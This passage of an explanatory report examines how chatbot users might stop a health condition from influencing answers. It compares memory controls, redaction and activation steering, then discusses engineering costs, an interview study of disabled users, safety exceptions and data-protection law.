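| Memory settings | The user's account | Keep a remembered condition out if every copy is gone or the chat is unpersonalised; no effect on the current conversation | Low; act on whole entries or whole chats | Moderate; users can read what is stored, but ChatGPT's summary is incomplete |
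| Redaction | Control of the text before it reaches the model | Exact for the deleted words; proxies and topics may remain | Low when part of the task needs the condition | Easy for the deleted words, harder for proxies |
| Blinded copy | A second, separate conversation or the model's programming interface | Same as redaction if the copy's answer goes straight to the user; lower if the informed model can change it | High if the task divides into parts | Fairly easy; anyone can read the copy's prompt and compare the two answers |
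| Internal editing | The activations, through an open-weight model or the company | Varies with the model, attribute and strength; untested for a user's illness | Potentially the highest, but edits have often changed other attributes too | Hardest; requires matched conversations, and probes to look for hidden traces |

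## Giving users the control in a deployed chatbot

Only the companies that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could offer their users a switch, labelled "Do not use my health condition", that edits the model's activations. The switch would look like any other setting. The company would have to prepare an edit for every condition the switch covers, redo the work for every new model, and apply each edit only to the messages it was meant for.

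### Building the switch

A direction works only in the model it came from, and the settings for using it also transfer badly. Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* describes a public demonstration that lets visitors steer a model towards any concept they choose. The developers began with Qwen 2.5 7B and reused the strengths that suited one concept for all the others. This didn't work because the same strength affects the model differently for different concepts. When they moved to Gemma 3 27B, the Qwen settings made the model almost unusable.

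They then generated 1,280 answers, covering eight choices of layers, five strengths, four concepts and eight prompts, and had a language model judge them. Editing five widely spaced layers kept the answers coherent at every strength, but editing all 38 candidate layers at a medium strength ruined 73% of the answers. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer in their hiring experiments without such damage, but they moved a score to a neutral value instead of pushing the model towards a concept.

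A switch for diabetes would need much larger tests. Detecting a 2-point gap takes about 9,800 conversations in each of two arms, so testing 50 conditions would take about 980,000 answers per model. The tests would have to be repeated for each new model, and *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry that releases new models every few weeks. A large company can automate most of this, but people still have to check, for each illness, that the conversations are realistic and the scoring is sensible.

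Average test results would not be enough either, because a direction can fail or backfire on particular inputs, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes. Steering can also weaken unrelated safeguards, so the company would have to repeat its general safety tests with each edit turned on.

The edit must also apply only to the intended user's conversation. Large services combine tokens from many users' conversations into one pass through the model, because this is much faster than running them separately. *vLLM Lens* describes a plug-in for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. The plug-in tracks where each user's tokens begin and end, and edits only the activations for the intended user's tokens. vLLM has no built-in way to edit activations, but the plug-in that Ko and colleagues maintain adds one and accepts a different direction, strength and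 set of layers for each request.

The size of a commercial model is probably not an obstacle to steering. In a February 2026 interview on Latent Space, staff of the interpretability company Goodfire demonstrated live steering of a model with a trillion parameters. Common steering libraries were more limited, however. In April, *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) reported that they did not yet handle large models split across several graphics processors.

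To limit the edit to chosen tasks, the software must decide before every answer whether to apply it. Ember, a steering service that Goodfire launched for developers, let them change a feature only when a particular pattern was detected in the conversation. A similar rule could turn the diabetes edit on for a cover letter. Turning it off when the user writes that they feel shaky takes more computation, because servers store and reuse what attention computed for earlier tokens. If the edit was on at the time, those stored values lack the diagnosis, and the software would have to process the whole conversation again.

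For the marathon schedule, splitting the task into separate requests would be simpler than switching the edit on and off between sentences.

### The cost of each answer

An affine edit adds very little computation. In a model such as Llama-2-Chat-13B, whose activations hold 5,120 numbers, the edit takes about 20,000 multiplications and additions per token in each layer, compared with about 650 million for the layer itself. Any noticeable delay therefore comes mostly from interrupting software that developers have tuned to run without pauses.

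In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured how much the editing slowed a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They added all-zero directions, which kept the answers the same length, so any loss of speed came from the editing. The table gives the drop in tokens per second.

| Edit | Many requests at once, short answers | Many requests at once, long answers | One request, short answers | One request, long answers |
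|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, one layer | 10.3% | 4.2% | 10.6% | 13.6% |
| One direction, all layers | 12.3% | 6.5% | 21.3% | 16.2% |
| Three directions, all layers | 18.9% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 23.0% |

At these rates, a busy service that edited all layers would need about 7% more hardware for long answers. The percentage is probably lower in bigger models, because their layers do more computation. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) reports a loss of only 0.9% to 4.0% for a more elaborate edit designed to limit side effects. A single user running a small model would notice the delay more.

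The larger expense is preparation, because somebody has to compute a new direction for each concept, as *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) points out.

### Products that steer internal features

As of late 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no documented setting that lets users edit activations. ChatGPT's controls for warmth and enthusiasm resemble steering sliders, but according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*, they probably extend the custom instructions feature, which works through text.

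The product closest to a consumer version is Clarity, a chatbot that Guide Labs opened to invited users in June. It runs on Steerling-8B, the company's model with labelled concepts. Plant and Guo (2026), in *Introducing Clarity*, describe a button that lets the user search for a concept, amplify or suppress it, and compare the new answer with the old one. In their example, the model described a computer scientist as a man, and suppressing a concept called "Person-Role Nouns" made the description gender-neutral.

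Plant and Guo suggest that this makes the chatbot more trustworthy for hiring, but neutral wording is weak evidence of equal decisions. A user worried about gender would be unlikely to search for a concept called "Person-Role Nouns". Someone trying to suppress the influence of diabetes on the chatbot's answers might have the same trouble finding the right concept.

Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (November 2024) suggested adjusting features for each user and offering sliders for communication preferences. The company has since deprecated its sparse autoencoder demo and API, according to a notice added in February 2026 that gives no reason. Researchers have built similar prototypes. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) used steering to let people set preferences such as budget or luxury, which is easier than removing a fact about the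 user.

### Running the model at home

A user with an open-weight model can insert the edit, choose its strength and keep the conversation on their own computer, all without anyone's permission. But they also have to find the direction and test it, and few people can run the thousands of matched conversations this requires. Steerling-8B needs about 18 gigabytes of graphics card memory, more than many home computers have, and is far less capable than a current commercial chatbot.

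The website Neuronpedia offers something in between. It runs open-weight models on its own servers and lets visitors steer them with sliders or through a programming interface, which allows up to 240 requests an hour. According to Neuronpedia's *Steering*, signed-in users can also upload their own directions. By default, the tool adds or subtracts a fixed amount, which is a poor way to remove a diagnosis. In the graph-paper example, subtracting 5 units along the diabetes direction lowers the score from 8 to the normal 3, but it also lowers the score from 3 to −2 if the user never mentioned diabetes. Another option multiplies the part of the activation along the direction by a chosen number, and choosing zero deletes that part exactly. With either option, the user's conversation goes to Neuronpedia's servers.

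Someone running a model at home also controls every word that enters its context, so they can leave the diagnosis out when they ask for a cover letter.

### What twelve disabled users wanted

In a study from September 2026, Taheri, Carrington and two other researchers asked 12 disabled adults in the United States what control they would want. The participants either used chatbots regularly or had cut back on using them. Eight reported more than one kind of disability, and five had a chronic illness, chronic pain or fatigue. The lead researcher, who is disabled, conducted the interviews, which lasted a median of 62 minutes.

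Six participants, when asked whether they had told a chatbot about their disability, first described an instruction they had given it. One blind participant asked the chatbot to avoid unnecessary punctuation because of their screen reader. Another participant asked for wheelchair-accessible outings but had never named the condition behind the request. Participants gave a diagnosis for medical tasks, or when they expected that doing so would save a long explanation. Giving a diagnosis did not always work. One participant had told the chatbot about their spinal muscular atrophy, which prevents them from standing, but it still warned them not to stand up too quickly.

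Participants also differed in whom they thought they were telling. Six found it easier to disclose to a chatbot than to people, mainly because it would not judge them. Three thought more about the company storing the data and told the chatbot less than they would tell a person they trusted. Another avoided having an account because they feared how the chatbot would assess them. One participant was quickly rejected for an internship at the company behind their chatbot and wondered whether the company had looked at their chat history.

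Seven participants welcomed the chatbot's memory because it saved them from repeating themselves. But the chatbot also brought what it remembered into other conversations. One participant had mentioned that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. After that, whenever the chatbot suggested drinking more water, it added a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. It also brought up the same person's diet when they wanted a restaurant for dinner with a friend. Another participant did research for clients, and the chatbot began to treat the clients' details as the participant's own.

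Taheri and colleagues asked about several possible controls. Eight participants discussed a toggle on each message that would set whether the chatbot remembered it, and four of them did not want it. One said they could not define in advance when a fact would be relevant. Another said they would never use the toggle because they did not notice what the chatbot saved. Of the other four, one found such options helpful, one thought the model needed better training, and two preferred other versions, such as a button for each chat or a time limit on each memory.

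Participants were more interested in four other kinds of control:

- *Scope* decides which conversations a fact may enter. Six participants discussed separate personas or sessions, but one thought that managing them would be overwhelming.
- *Retention* decides how long the company keeps a fact. One participant wanted a project's details forgotten when the project ended and suggested a general limit of a year.
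- *Access* decides who can see it. One would let the chatbot remember everything as long as nobody else could open the account.
- *Provenance* shows where a remembered fact came from and why the chatbot is using it. One participant asked for this directly, and all five who discussed a visible record of stored information liked the idea.

These counts show a range of views but can't be used to estimate how common those views are among disabled people in general. Most participants were experienced with technology, and the interviewer had proposed several of the designs. Taheri and colleagues treat access, retention and provenance as proposals to test, because each rests on one or two accounts.

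### What an internal edit could provide

| What participants wanted | Could an edit provide it? |
|---|---|
| Scope | Partly. It could suppress a condition in some tasks, but other software would have to choose the tasks. |
| Retention | No. The text stays in storage. |
| Access | No. Anyone who can open the account can still read the chats. |
| Provenance | No. This requires a record of which memory entered the context. |
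| Fewer unwanted warnings | Possibly, by turning down caution, though nobody has tested this for a user's illness. |
| Answers that respect stated needs | No. A poor edit could make this worse. |

An edit has one advantage over the toggle that half of the eight declined. The toggle requires a decision when the user states a fact, but an edit takes effect when the model answers, so software can first check whether the fact is relevant to the request. However, a memory system can make the same check then and leave the fact out of the context, which takes fewer resources and removes it completely. This would also work for the bottle cap, a detail too specific for any company to build a direction for.

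A list of diagnoses also fits badly with how these people disclosed personal information. If a switch for spinal muscular atrophy also weakened a request for wheelchair access, it would remove the information the user most wanted the chatbot to use. Five participants already had the opposite complaint, that their chatbots had ignored physical limits they had clearly stated.

### A switch that can also diagnose

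The company has to know which condition to suppress. If users select it from a list, the company gains a record that they probably have it, perhaps a clearer one than anything in their chats. If software detects the condition instead, the company has to screen every user for illnesses, and most people flagged for a rare condition would not have it.

Applying the edit to everyone who wants health information ignored, whatever their condition, would avoid both problems. The software would not need to know who has diabetes, because an affine edit gives every conversation the same score along the diabetes direction. But to make the edit, the server must first compute the original score, v·h, for each token, and that score roughly indicates whether the user has diabetes. The best direction for editing is usually worse at detection than one trained for it, but the company could still log the scores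 and learn something about users' health. A trustworthy switch would discard the scores immediately, and outside auditors would need to check that it did.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, describe a similar conflict in recommendation systems. A profile that users can read and correct gives them more control, but it can also describe their lives more completely and more invasively. They argue that some inferences should remain unavailable unless the user authorises them.

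The same problem affects any display meant to show whether the switch is working. TalkTuner's dashboard showed users what the chatbot had inferred about their age and gender. In *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) built an interface that displays activations linked to six personality traits in real time. A version for illnesses would let users check what the model had inferred, but it would also show a possible diagnosis to anyone who shared the account. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants was using a sibling's account.

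### When a condition protects the user

Letting users suppress a health condition's influence on the chatbot's answers can be dangerous even if the edit works perfectly, because the chatbot then answers as if it didn't know about the condition. With that influence suppressed, someone with a peanut allergy might ask for a satay recipe, someone with an eating disorder might ask for a strict diet, and someone with depression might ask how much of a sleeping pill would be dangerous.

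The first argument for allowing this is that users can already open an unpersonalised chat and leave the condition out. Adults also routinely decide what to tell a waiter or an employer about their condition, and they often know more about it than the chatbot does. For example, someone who has had a peanut allergy for thirty years may not need to be told that satay contains peanuts.

One interview participant was tired of warnings about losing disability benefits and suggested a setting that would let users declare themselves experts and opt out of such precautions. Safety exceptions also tend to spread, because almost any request can be linked to some risk. For example, the benchmark treated margarita ingredients as risky for a user with depression. Control may even improve safety, because a chatbot cannot protect users from dangers they haven't disclosed, and another participant said they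 might disclose more if they had more control over what the company kept.

The case for exceptions is that suppressing a condition differs from never having mentioned it. People who have told a chatbot about an allergy may rely on it to warn them, and may forget that they turned on the switch months ago for a cover letter. A missing warning can also be fatal, while an unnecessary one wastes a few seconds.

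The illness itself may affect the user's choice of setting. An eating disorder can lead people to hide it, so a setting chosen during a relapse may not reflect what they want at other times. Suicidal intent can develop within hours, so a setting chosen last month is a poor guide to how the chatbot should respond tonight. Liu and colleagues ask more generally whether an assistant should follow a user's explicit instruction, immediate desire, earlier commitments or inferred well-being. They treat this as a question about autonomy and paternalism that better software cannot settle.

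The strength of each case depends on the example. For the allergy, the switch could exclude food and medicines by default and let an adult include them after a clear warning. This would prevent most accidents while leaving the decision to the user. The eating disorder is harder. An exception only for dangerous requests, such as extreme diets, would interfere least, but it would still overrule someone who had made a considered choice. The case for an exception is strongest for suicidal intent, because the danger is immediate and the person may later be glad of the interruption.

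Companies have withheld some control from users before. Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety* reports that the company removed features linked to harmful content before releasing Ember and let safety researchers apply for access. OpenAI also keeps an exception for limited safety-related context in its unpersonalised chats.

A separate program could check for danger without giving the edited model the diagnosis. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts of a man whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged for nearly a month. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages. A separate checker can therefore identify a problem that the chatbot is making worse, but this protects users only if the company acts on the flags.

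If such a checker reads only the current message, it may miss that a question about sleeping pills comes from someone with a history of depression. Reading earlier messages too would help, but it would reduce the user's privacy, because the company would still be using the information the user wanted ignored. The company should therefore label the setting accurately, for example as "Do not use my health condition, except in safety checks".

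Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol that includes similar referrals. It is debatable whether a general assistant with memory counts as a companion. Both laws concern what a user expresses rather than what illness they have, so a company could suppress the influence of a depression diagnosis and still respond when someone writes that they want to die.

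### Data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveals their health status. Data can qualify even if it reveals that status only indirectly. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even though the customer may be buying them for somebody else. By the same reasoning, a stored note that a user probably has diabetes, inferred from a pump alarm, would almost certainly be health data too.

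Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. For a chatbot, the most likely exception is explicit consent for stated purposes. The user can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A company could therefore ask for separate consent to use a diagnosis in meal plans and in letters, which is close to the scope some of the interviewed users wanted.

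Article 21 of the GDPR gives users a right to object to profiling, which the regulation defines as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, including their health. An objection to profiling for direct marketing is final. For other purposes, the right applies only when the company relies on a public task or its own legitimate interests as the legal basis. The user must give grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons that override them. Article 22 restricts decisions made entirely by software that have legal or similarly significant effects. It could apply to an automatic job rejection but is unlikely to apply to a dinner suggestion.

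The GDPR probably covers activations, although it does not mention them, because it applies to any automated operation on information about an identifiable person, however briefly the information exists. Whether an activation is *health* data is less certain, because its 5,120 numbers reveal nothing about a person's health until someone interprets them. The case is much stronger for a probe's output and for the score v·h in the edit, which do reveal something about the person's health. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on this. The question matters less if the user has typed "I have type 1 diabetes", because that message is already health data.

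Two American states address inference more directly. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning, and counts inferring it as collecting it. The company needs consent unless the inference is necessary for something the user requested. California's privacy law counts inferences used to build a profile as personal information, and since 2025 it has specified that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

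Californians can also limit a company's use of their sensitive information, but only if the company processes it to infer characteristics about them. Adding a detector for illnesses could therefore make this rule apply to a chatbot that might otherwise have been exempt.

None of these laws requires a company to edit activations. A company can comply by deleting the diagnosis or keeping it out of the context. An edit that leaves the original message in storage would not satisfy a valid deletion request. The GDPR exempts household activities, so it does not apply to someone who runs an open-weight model for purely personal purposes.
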